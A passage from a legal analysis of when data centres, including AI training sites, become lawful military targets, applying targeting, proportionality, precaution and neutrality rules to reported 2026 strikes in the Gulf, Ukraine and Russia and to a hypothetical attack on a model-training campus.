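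Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, while Iran, Israel and the United States are not. This makes little difference here because, as CCDCOE's *Military objectives* explains, the ICRC regards the Protocol's definition as customary law in every kind of armed conflict. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* uses the same two-part definition but interprets one part more widely than most States do.

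The attacker must apply the test to each object separately. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Michael Schmitt explains that no State may declare an entire sector, network or industry a military objective. Even if one of a company's data centres qualifies, its others may not.

### Contribution by use or intended use

Few data centres qualify as military objectives by nature, which covers things with an inherent military character, such as warplanes. Location might matter if the building stood inside a military base. In most cases its status depends on its current use or on its purpose, meaning how the enemy intends to use it later.

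Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt wrote in Just Security in March 2026 that a data centre obviously contributes to military action if it processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. A centre that held only the personnel records of civilian park rangers would not contribute, even if the rangers worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers. The threshold is fairly low, and a centre can meet it even if nearly all its customers are civilians.

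To be a military objective, a data centre must itself serve the armed forces, so a contract between its owner and the army is not enough. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all supply the Pentagon's main cloud programme, but most of their buildings may have nothing to do with it. According to The Intercept (2026), Microsoft reserves two groups of data centres, in Iowa and Virginia, for the Pentagon alone. Google says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and separate closed networks. An enemy could easily classify Microsoft's reserved sites, but would need detailed intelligence to classify any particular Google building.

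Lawyers disagree more about intended use. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military purposes, not merely that it could be converted to them. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, take a broader view in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They argue that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. They also think that privately owned computers with exceptional processing power might be military objectives before any armed force uses them, because an enemy could use them for work such as battlefield simulations.

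Schmitt's standard is safer because AI chips can do almost any kind of computing. If processing power were enough to make a data centre a military objective, nearly every large AI data centre in a country at war could become a target. Alcala and Nasu do warn against presuming that such sites are targetable. Their main example, the American supercomputer El Capitan, is weak support for the wider view, because it already supports the United States' nuclear weapons programme and would be a military objective by its present use. Their point about contracts is stronger, at least where the contract commits a particular building to military work.

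### A definite advantage at the time

The advantage must be concrete, not hypothetical, although the American manual says it need not be immediate. It must also be military, so economic loss, public fear and the hope that the enemy will give up do not count. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission blurred this point when it treated "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as an evident military advantage. Schmitt rejects that reasoning because the advantage would no longer have to be military, and any attack that hurt civilians badly enough could qualify.

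Cloud computing makes the military advantage of destroying a data centre harder to judge because customers often keep copies of their data in several places. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one copy still gives the attacker a definite advantage, though perhaps a small one. Alcala and Nasu doubt that it always does. Suppose an army keeps the same satellite images in four data centres, and any of them can take over from the others within seconds. Destroying one would change almost nothing, so Alcala and Nasu seem right about that case. The answer would be different if the attacker planned to destroy all four, or if the army also needed the computing power of the destroyed centre and could not replace it.

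A building can also lose its military status. If the army moves its work elsewhere and there is no good reason to expect the work to return, the building becomes a civilian object again. An army may need weeks to empty a warehouse, but it can move software to another data centre in minutes. Intelligence that was accurate when planners chose the target may therefore be wrong when the missile arrives.

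### When the attacker is unsure

Attackers can rarely see what happens inside a data centre. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". Under the prevailing rule, an attacker in doubt about an object's status must treat it as civilian. The American manual also requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information shows it is a military objective.

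Some doubt nearly always remains, and the law doesn't set a percentage for how much is too much. Klonowska and Schmitt would consider how valuable the attack would be, how likely it is to succeed, how uncertain the commander is, and how much civilians would suffer from a mistake. A commander might therefore need less certainty to attack servers that seem to be guiding missiles towards a city than to attack servers that seem to hold old maps.

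This is realistic, but it gives attackers a reason to exaggerate the value of their targets. The presumption of civilian status offers little protection unless the commander needs evidence about the particular building to rebut it. A general belief that the enemy uses commercial cloud services should not be enough, because almost every modern army uses them.

### Buildings with military and civilian customers

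Lawyers call an object that serves both soldiers and civilians "dual-use", but the law has no intermediate category, so a data centre is either a military objective or a civilian object.

Suppose an army rents 50 of the 1,000 server racks in a single building. On the majority view, the whole building becomes a military objective once any part of it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. Schmitt prefers a minority view, under which the rest of the building remains civilian if the attacker can identify the 50 racks and strike only them. The choice between the two views makes little difference when the only available weapon would burn down the building, but it matters when the army's racks are in a separate wing or hackers could disable those racks alone.

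When a campus has several buildings, the attacker must assess each one separately on either view. Schmitt compares this to a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel. The other tanks remain civilian, and calling the whole depot a "facility" does not change that. Even when a building is a military objective, the expected civilian harm may make attacking it unlawful.

Moffet and Travers take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, arguing that an attack on a shared data centre may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on a rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which they read as forbidding a broad cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre when a more focused one would do. Their position would protect civilians better, but it is hard to reconcile with the majority view. If the whole building is the military objective, a bomb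 aimed at it is aimed at a lawful target, and the damage to civilians has to be judged under separate rules.

UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* also raises the question of whether the data in a shared building could itself be a military objective. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that data was not an "object". The question matters little to a pilot, who has to hit the building anyway, but more to a hacker who could delete an army's targeting files and leave every machine intact. If data is an object, the hacker must check that each file is military before deleting it. If it is not, this part of the law does not directly protect civilian files.

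### Objects that pay for the war

The United States counts objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" as military objectives. On this view, its forces could attack an oil field that supplies no military fuel if the export revenue paid for the enemy's war. Most States and commentators reject this. Nearly every productive business helps to pay for a war through its taxes, and nobody can say whether the money from a particular oil field would have reached the army. A refinery that fuels tanks is a lawful target without this argument, because its use makes it a military objective.

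Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil have made the dispute more urgent. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* asks whether all of the sites Ukraine has hit meet the accepted definition. The American "war-sustaining" argument could also extend to a data centre that processes tax payments or sells cloud services abroad. The United States has reason to be careful with this argument, because an enemy that adopted it would find more targets there than anywhere else. Moffet and Travers count over 12,000 data centres worldwide, 45 percent of them American.

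### Data centres in neutral States

Armed forces can also rent computers in a country that has stayed out of the war. According to Just Security, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from Vili Lehdonvirta's research group DIESL, reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022.

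Even if a data centre in a neutral State meets the definition of a military objective, the law of neutrality protects the territory it stands on. The fifth Hague Convention of 1907 makes neutral territory inviolable and forbids warring States to set up their own military communications stations there. But a neutral State does not have to stop them from using telephone cables and radio equipment that belong to it or to private companies, as long as it treats both sides alike.

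Lawyers have to apply rules written for the telegraph to cloud computing. A server that only relays an army's messages resembles a telephone exchange, which a neutral State may let the army use, but one that selects the army's targets looks more like a command post. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would forbid a neutral State from knowingly letting either side conduct cyber operations from its territory, and would let the injured side take the steps necessary to stop them if the neutral State did not. To bomb the data centre, the injured side would also need a justification under the UN Charter for using force against the neutral State.

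The law of armed conflict governed the 2026 strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran attacked American bases in both countries, which might have raised the question of when a State may strike its enemy on neutral territory. But Iran also attacked other places there, which put it in an armed conflict with both countries, so the legality of the strikes did not depend on the law of neutrality.

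### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates with Shahed 136 drones. Amazon said that the drones had "directly struck" both sites and that another drone had damaged a third site, in Bahrain, by landing near it (Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). The strikes cut power and weakened buildings, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Banking and food-delivery apps failed in the Emirates. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, also lists disruption at the taxi company Careem and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay.

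Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report that another drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April. It also cites a claim by Iranian state media that Iran attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. On 30 April, Amazon said that neither its Emirati nor its Bahraini region could support customers' applications, and that it was still not billing customers there (Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026)). Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of buildings placed far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. In September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirati zones, or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*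 (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iranian state television gave a different reason, that the attack was meant "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. If that was the real reason, the attack was unlawful, because the attacker must classify a target before striking it. Iran may have phrased its accusation badly. On 11 March, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 sites belonging to American technology companies and called them enemy infrastructure. A company's ties to the Pentagon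 or to Israel's armed forces do not make all of its offices and data centres military objectives.

Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force used the Amazon sites. Klonowska and Schmitt note that the Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises, and they doubt that it would have stored classified data in the Emirates. If the sites had any military role, they think it was more likely to be helping to run AI, which responds faster when the computers are nearby. Other States' forces might also have used the sites. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful unless the sites had a military use or were almost certain to have one later, but they leave open whether either was the case.

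Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, is closer to Klonowska and Schmitt. Buzatu accepts that data centres may become military objectives by supporting military AI, and notes reports that such systems helped American forces find about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. But Buzatu does not treat the public record as conclusive about what the Amazon sites did. This caution seems right, because whether the strikes were war crimes would also depend on what the Iranian commanders knew. Still, the presumption of civilian status counts against Iran, which has published nothing about these buildings that would overcome it.

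The Bahrain site hit in March needs separate treatment because the answer depends on what Iran was aiming at. If Iran aimed the drone at the data centre and missed, it still attacked the data centre and had to show that the data centre was a military objective. If Iran was aiming at something else nearby, that target had to be a military objective, and the damage to Amazon's building was incidental.

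Present law protects data centres only while they remain civilian objects. SMEX maintains that they should never be lawful targets, which is a reasonable goal for a new agreement.

### The reported strikes in Tehran

Much less is public about data centres in Iran. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX cites civil society reports of at least two strikes and says one site reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guard. Georgia Tech, citing The Jerusalem Post, describes an 11 March missile strike, apparently by American or Israeli forces, on a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah. These accounts may overlap, and none gives an official justification or the duration of the damage.

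A link to the Revolutionary Guard would strengthen the case for a strike, because the Guard is part of Iran's armed forces. But the Guard also has large commercial interests, so the attacker would still need to know whether the building processed military intelligence or the accounts of a construction firm. The bank is a harder case. If its servers managed the army's fuel and weapons purchases, they might contribute to military action directly enough to qualify as a military objective. If the bank only held the government's money, the attacker would have to rely on the American war-sustaining view. Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to determine whether the Tehran strikes were crimes, but they warn that such attacks risk being indiscriminate.

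### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia intensified its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications from mid-September 2026. Russian attacks that month damaged at least six data centres, and a strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The next night, strikes damaged equipment at the internet companies CityHost, MiroHost and CRAZY Network (*Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages*, NV, 2026).

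The strikes' effects varied widely. When Russia hit a Datagroup data centre on 25 September, the company kept all its services running from backup sites. A Cosmonova data centre had to shut down the following day, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

Russia, unlike Iran, has named a military function for some of its targets. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that data centres run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar supplied fast internet to Ukrainian troops. Two days later, the ministry said that the Parkovy and Bimobail centres in Kyiv processed and transmitted data for the army (Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Two Data Centers in Kiev and Cargo Vessels* (2026)). By 6 October, it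 claimed to have hit Parkovy again and three other sites, all "used in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces" (Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026)).

If troops depended on these centres for communications, the centres contributed to military action, and disabling them could offer a definite advantage. But in its short statements the ministry asserted military use without giving evidence. The phrase used on 6 October is especially weak, because one could say that almost any large company serves the army's interests in wartime. After the first strike, Russia also needed new grounds for believing that Parkovy was still a military objective.

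The US-based Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). If the only benefit Russia expected was a weaker economy, the strikes were unlawful. A mixed motive would not make them unlawful, provided each data centre met both parts of the test for a military objective.

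The Cosmonova strike interrupted television broadcasts, as did NATO's bombing of Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade in 1999. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that the Belgrade building could be a target if it was part of the military communications network, but doubted that stopping propaganda would have been enough to make it one. By the same reasoning, Russia could not justify the Cosmonova strike solely by what the channels broadcast.

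### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine attacked five data centres in Russia in eleven days. Three belonged to Yandex, the country's largest technology company, which has six large data centres. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026) gives the dates and places. The information about damage at the Yandex sites comes from the company's own statements, as reported by Antoniuk and by Benson in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026).

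| Date in October 2026 | Site | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown; the site houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Part of the infrastructure disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown; the site houses Yandex's third supercomputer |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Strike on a data centre and AI hub of Russia's largest bank |
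| 18 | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Strike on a data centre of Russia's equivalent of Facebook |

The three Yandex sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Yandex has not said whether the supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, were damaged. It reported no injuries at Kaluga, and Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports none at Sasovo.

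The disruption spread far beyond Yandex. Its cloud division had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, though nobody has said how many lost service. People had trouble with email, taxis and payments, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings. DIESL also lists airport websites and glucose monitors among the disrupted services. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who expect repairs to take months or years.

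President Volodymyr Zelensky justified the attacks as retaliation, saying "We always respond in kind." Retaliation is not a legal defence here, because Additional Protocol I forbids its parties to attack civilian objects in reprisal, and Russia's own violations would not release Ukraine from that ban. Ukraine therefore needs to show that each site was a military objective. In July, after Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees, Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied components for drones. If true, that would satisfy the first part of the test. He offered no comparable explanation in his remark about the data centres.

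Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine the justifications on both sides. Коледа (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, an article on a pro-Russian news site, cites them as saying that Ukraine's strikes may be unlawful because Ukraine has not shown any military use of the sites. The criticism is sound, but the article applies it only to Ukraine. Russia has made specific claims about some of its targets without publishing proof. A State may reasonably keep intelligence secret, but until it shares some of it, other governments cannot tell whether a strike was lawful.

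Ukraine may have targeted Yandex as a whole company. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* makes that argument about the retailer Wildberries. Ukraine announced a cyber operation against Wildberries' payment systems and contact centres, which had nothing to do with drone parts, as part of the same campaign as the drone strikes. The supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir suggest that Ukraine chose Yandex sites more selectively, but they would explain only two of the three strikes.

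Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Slowing a rival's commercial AI industry is an economic advantage, and it becomes a military one only if Russia's armed forces were using the computers or Ukraine had reliable evidence that they would. DIESL finds that only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex, but that does not show what the supercomputers were used for or who was paying for their time.

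Sberbank and VKontakte raise similar doubts, because retail banking and running a social network are civilian activities. The Balakovo hub could be a military objective if it hosted a military AI project, and the St Petersburg servers could be if they carried military communications, but neither use has been publicly established.

### Case 4: training a powerful model

State B would breach the UN Charter by bombing State A's campus in Case 4, but the military-objective test would still apply because the first missile would start an armed conflict. The test would also apply if a war had already begun for another reason.

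The two halls that State A's armed forces use are probably military objectives if they process intelligence, plan operations or run military software. If they are separate buildings, State B may target only those two. If all ten halls are parts of one building, the entire building would be a military objective under the majority view, including the computers that train the new model and the emergency-call system. Whether the training computers are part of a military objective could therefore depend more on the layout of the campus than on what the model can do.

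Suppose the ten halls are separate and the new model is training in the other eight. A comparable site is the Amazon data centre in Indiana where Anthropic used 500,000 chips to help build Claude. American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up their air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer at Harvard, told The Intercept he thought the site could be a target if it was currently training a model that armed forces use in operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Past training would not be enough. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the centre must be in military use now or be planned for it.

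State B could compare the eight halls to an arms factory, which an enemy may bomb before the weapons reach the army. The comparison works if State A has committed the model to its armed forces. Otherwise, the model is more like the ordinary electronic parts in Schmitt's discussion of the Wildberries warehouses. Those parts could go into drones but remain civilian until the army buys them or somebody definitely commits them to military production.

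The table shows how the two main views of intended use apply to the eight halls, assuming that destroying the halls would offer a definite military advantage.

| What State B can prove | Schmitt's standard | Alcala and Nasu's wider view |
|---|---|---|
| The halls are training a very powerful general-purpose model | Civilian | Possibly a military objective, because of the halls' computing power |
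| State A's armed forces have a contract to use the finished model | A military objective if the evidence shows that the halls will in fact serve those forces | Probably a military objective |
| The forces already use the model, and the halls are improving it for their operations | Military objective | Military objective |
| Training has ended, the forces run the model elsewhere, and the halls serve only civilians | Civilian, unless the forces will return | Probably civilian, though the halls' computing power leaves some doubt |

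That assumption about advantage could easily be wrong. If State A keeps up-to-date copies of the partly trained model and spare chips at another site, destroying the eight halls might delay training by only a few days. If it has no other suitable computers, the delay could be long enough to matter in a war. State B would also have to show that the delay would weaken State A's armed forces, because a general fear of future dominance would not be enough.

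The evidence of military use will probably be clearest once State A's forces have the finished model. By then they can copy it to other data centres, so attacking the halls where it was trained may bring much less military advantage.

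## Weighing civilian harm and choosing the means

An attack on a data centre can be unlawful even if the data centre is a military objective. Proportionality in attack forbids a strike whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with its expected military advantage. The duty of precaution requires the attacker to keep that harm as low as feasible. Both rules belong to the law of armed conflict, so to apply them to Case 4, we assume that State A and State B are already at war for some other reason. We also assume that State A's forces plan operations in the two halls they use, which makes those halls military objectives.

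### How the two rules work

Under Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must weigh the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it expects against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Customary law contains the same rule, so it also binds States outside the Protocol. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. A strike that kills five civilians may be excessive if it destroys only a few old trucks, while one that kills fifty may be lawful if it stops missiles from reaching a city. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have expected before the attack, regardless of the outcome.

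An attacker must take precautions even when the expected harm is proportionate. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger.

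In Case 4, a warning would let the staff leave and give State A time to move the emergency-call system to another site. But State A's forces could use the same time to move their planning software, and State B would then bomb two halls of idle machines. State B could therefore reasonably decide that circumstances do not permit a warning.

State B would then have to consider the timing of the strike more carefully. Michael Schmitt suggests in Just Security that Ukraine may have struck the Wildberries warehouses in the early morning because fewer civilians would be there. If more than ninety people work on State A's campus by day, State B should attack at night unless it has a good military reason not to, although this would do much less to protect people who need an ambulance.

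### Which harm counts

State B must count deaths and injuries among civilian staff and damage to nearby civilian buildings. It must also count some harm far from the explosion. Schmitt gives the example of a power cut that interrupts hospital care, sewage treatment and emergency response. An attacker must count the resulting deaths, injuries, illness and damage if they are reasonably foreseeable, though the limits of that duty are unclear.

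Suppose the four million people served by the campus make 6,000 emergency calls a day, and one call in 600 concerns somebody who will die without help. A complete outage would then kill ten people a day. If State A needed six days to restore the service, sixty people would die for lack of help, perhaps more than the strike would kill among the staff. If another centre took over within an hour, the expected number of deaths from the outage would be less than one. State B therefore needs to know whether a working backup exists.

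Inconvenience does not count as civilian harm. Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts after Iran's strikes on Amazon. An attacker could ignore that problem unless it led to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a civilian system's loss of function counts as harm when nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would count it in some circumstances.

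Fire and pollution could also harm people outside the campus. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) calls for a better understanding of these risks as such attacks become more common. State B should at least consider what would burn or leak and who lives downwind.

Indirect harm is hard to foresee because outsiders rarely know what runs in a data centre. A commander is not responsible for consequences that no reasonable commander could have foreseen. State B cannot use that excuse for disrupting the emergency-call system if it knows that the campus runs it. After the outages of 2026, State B would also find it hard to claim that nobody expected a strike on a large data centre to disrupt services far away.

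### Two views of a shared building

If all ten halls are parts of one building, State B must decide how to treat the building's civilian contents. Klonowska and Schmitt attribute to the United States and Israel the view that an entire indivisible building is a military objective, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The ICRC holds instead that the attacker must count damage to servers it can identify as purely civilian and try to avoid that damage.

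The two views could also give different answers about the emergency callers. In the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025), Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier distinguish harm outside the target from the loss of the target's own civilian functions. They cite the military manuals of the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark for the whole-object view. Under that view, as they describe it, the attacker does not have to count harm caused by ending the target's civilian use. They include the deaths of patients whose hospital loses power because the station supplying it was bombed. The callers in Case 4 are in the same position as those patients.

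Klonowska and Schmitt disagree with this and say that both views require an attacker to count indirect deaths, including those that follow from the loss of a medical service. Their account fits the treaty better. Article 51(5)(b) covers "incidental loss of civilian life" and makes no exception for people who depended on the target. A State may have a plausible reason to treat the servers as part of the military objective, but that reason does not extend to the people who call for ambulances.

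The table assumes that the ten halls form a single building.

| Expected harm | Whole-object view | ICRC's view |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury of civilian staff | Counts | Counts |
| Death of callers who get no help | Should count, though lawyers describe this view differently | Counts |
| Damage to civilian servers in the building | Does not count | Counts if State B can identify them |
| Damage to a civilian building next door | Counts | Counts |
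| A day without shopping or banking apps | Does not count | Does not count |

If the halls are separate buildings, the choice of view matters much less, because State B must count any damage that spreads to the eight civilian halls.

### Deleted data and disabled systems

A cyber operation might disable State A's planning software without physically damaging anything. Governments disagree about whether such an operation is an "attack", which matters because the proportionality rule and most of the required precautions apply only to attacks.

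Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, compare the positions governments have published. Of the 24 States that address the meaning of "attack", six require physical harm, twelve accept something less, and six leave the question open. Such counts depend on how researchers classify vague phrases, and Kis Kelemen counts more governments as requiring physical harm.

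Israel takes one of the clearest of the stricter positions, counting a loss of function as an attack only when physical damage causes the loss or is expected to result from it, as when a power cut at a military airfield is likely to make an aircraft crash. By contrast, Japan gives loss of function at medical institutions as an example of an attack, and Costa Rica would include ransomware that encrypts data.

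Fewer governments have taken a position on whether data is an "object". Biggio and Kastelic found eleven, of which seven say yes, two say no and two think the question needs more study. Israel and Denmark, the two that say no, understand an object as something visible and tangible, but they accept that deleting data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The ICRC argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, from the protection for civilian objects would create an important gap. This is persuasive, because it would be odd to protect a paper archive but not its digital version.

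Biggio and Kastelic test these positions on a hypothetical cyber operation against the power supply of two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. If the attacker expects fires, every government would call the operation an attack, but they would disagree about whether the lost records count as civilian harm. If the attacker expects only deleted data, governments with a stricter definition of an attack would say that none has taken place. Article 57(1) would still require the attacker to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Biggio and Kastelic say in one place that the ban on targeting civilian objects would also apply, and in another that it would not, so an adviser should assume that it does.

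Another article from the Lieber Institute argues that the duty of constant care is the most promising source of protection for data in wartime. The duty has the advantage of covering all military operations, which avoids the dispute over whether data counts as an object. But it does not specify how much harm would make an operation unlawful, so a government could delete another country's pension records and still claim to have taken care.

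These disputes matter less for the emergency-call system than for ordinary records. Switching off emergency calls for several days would foreseeably kill people, so it would be an attack even on the stricter view. In June 2024, for example, a cyber attack disrupted blood services at London hospitals, and Kolb and Germanier report that it caused one death and fourteen cases of moderate harm.

Biggio and Kastelic argue that, if data is an object, the duty to choose the least harmful target could require State B to attack the military files instead of the building, provided this offered a similar advantage. Code that spread uncontrollably from military to civilian data would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

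### The people who work on the campus

Civilian technicians keep their protection when they work inside a military objective. Their deaths count as civilian harm on both views of shared buildings, whereas the deaths of soldiers on site do not. Civilians may lawfully be targeted only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) sets out the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation. The person's act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, kill or injure protected people, or damage protected objects. It must cause that harm directly or form part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be designed to help one side at the other's expense.

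A technician who keeps the cooling system running for all ten halls does not meet the second condition. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model during an operation, using intelligence from that morning, probably comes close to meeting all three. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might make the same argument about anyone who refines a model for identifying targets. That argument would go too far for an engineer who finished the work months before any attack, since workers in an arms factory also remain civilians.

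It may become harder to tell which staff have lost their protection from attack. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many military AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers, and that armed forces that do not fully understand these products will rely on suppliers' advice while using them. If State A's forces worked this way, a few of the ninety staff might lose their protection during certain shifts. State B would still have to count everyone else in the building when weighing civilian harm, and it would rarely know which engineer was doing what.

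### What State A owes its own civilians

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I and customary law also require a defending State to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. McKenzie and Massingham explain in *Taking Care Against the Computer* (2021) that, at its most basic, this means putting military installations where an attack on them would not endanger civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt note in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime choices about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war starts.

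In their earlier analysis of the Amazon strikes, Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to reduce that risk. A State can keep its military work out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea, for example, built a dedicated military centre, and North Korea's attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. If a State needs a commercial provider, it can ask for physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. Failing that, it can avoid buildings that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

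State A has taken none of these steps if its two halls share a building with the emergency-call system. Whether that breaches Article 58 depends on what else was feasible. Israel argues that large technology companies offer computing power and storage that State-owned centres cannot match. Hickey and colleagues add that companies often cannot separate military work from civilian work when a government buys an ordinary commercial service. Providers may use access controls to keep the two apart while running both on the same machines. Those controls might help a hacker avoid civilian data, but they would not protect that data from a fire. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty ever requires strict physical separation.

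In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that States build large AI data centres in remote places, which they compare to the Cold War idea of keeping missile sites away from cities. Remote siting would protect people who would otherwise live nearby, but it would not protect the four million callers in Case 4 unless State A ran their service somewhere else. A remote campus used only for AI would also be easier to attack lawfully. That fits the paper's strategy, which relies on each side being able to threaten the other's projects, but a government might not want to make its main AI site an easier target.

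Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, recommend geographic dispersion instead. When work is spread over several sites, losing one does less damage to both soldiers and civilians. But dispersion may also put military objectives near more towns. State A could avoid much of this problem by dispersing civilian services while keeping its military computing at a few dedicated sites.

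State A could also help by telling its enemy what the campus does. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian nature of their facilities and the harm an attack could cause, because an attacker must take that information into account. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations, but the emblem may not solve the problem of shared buildings.

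If State A neglected these duties, or deliberately put the emergency-call system beside its military halls to deter an attack, it would be responsible for that breach. State B would still have to apply the rules on proportionality and precautions, since the callers did not choose where State A put its computers.

### What a strike would achieve

An attacker needs as much evidence for the expected military advantage as for the expected civilian harm. Bombing a data centre, for example, achieves very little if the opposing army can soon run the same software elsewhere.

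UNIDIR says an attacker must assess military advantage regardless of backups. Klonowska and Schmitt would take backups into account when weighing the advantage against civilian harm. Their view is better because attackers who could ignore backups could justify serious civilian harm by an advantage they knew they would not get.

Suppose State A can move its planning software to another site within ten minutes of an attack. If State B is about to fly rescue helicopters past air defences that depend on the software, a ten-minute outage could be very valuable. On an ordinary night it would bring almost no military advantage, and even a few deaths among the staff could be excessive. State B must also treat civilian and military backups consistently. It cannot assume without evidence that the emergency-call system will recover quickly and the army's software will not.

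If State A had copied the new model's weights to another site, striking the eight halls where it is training the model would only cause a delay. Once training ends, the model may run at many sites at once, as Claude and ChatGPT already do, according to Vox. If State A's forces used the model at five sites, State B could count the combined advantage of striking all five in one operation, but it would also have to count the civilian harm at every site. State B would gain little if State A had a sixth site that State B did not know about.

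Even a short delay to a model that could determine the outcome of the war may be very valuable if State A's forces are about to use it in a particular offensive. Otherwise the delay is hardly a concrete and direct advantage, and it cannot justify the same loss of life as stopping an attack planned for tomorrow.

### When the system has already spread

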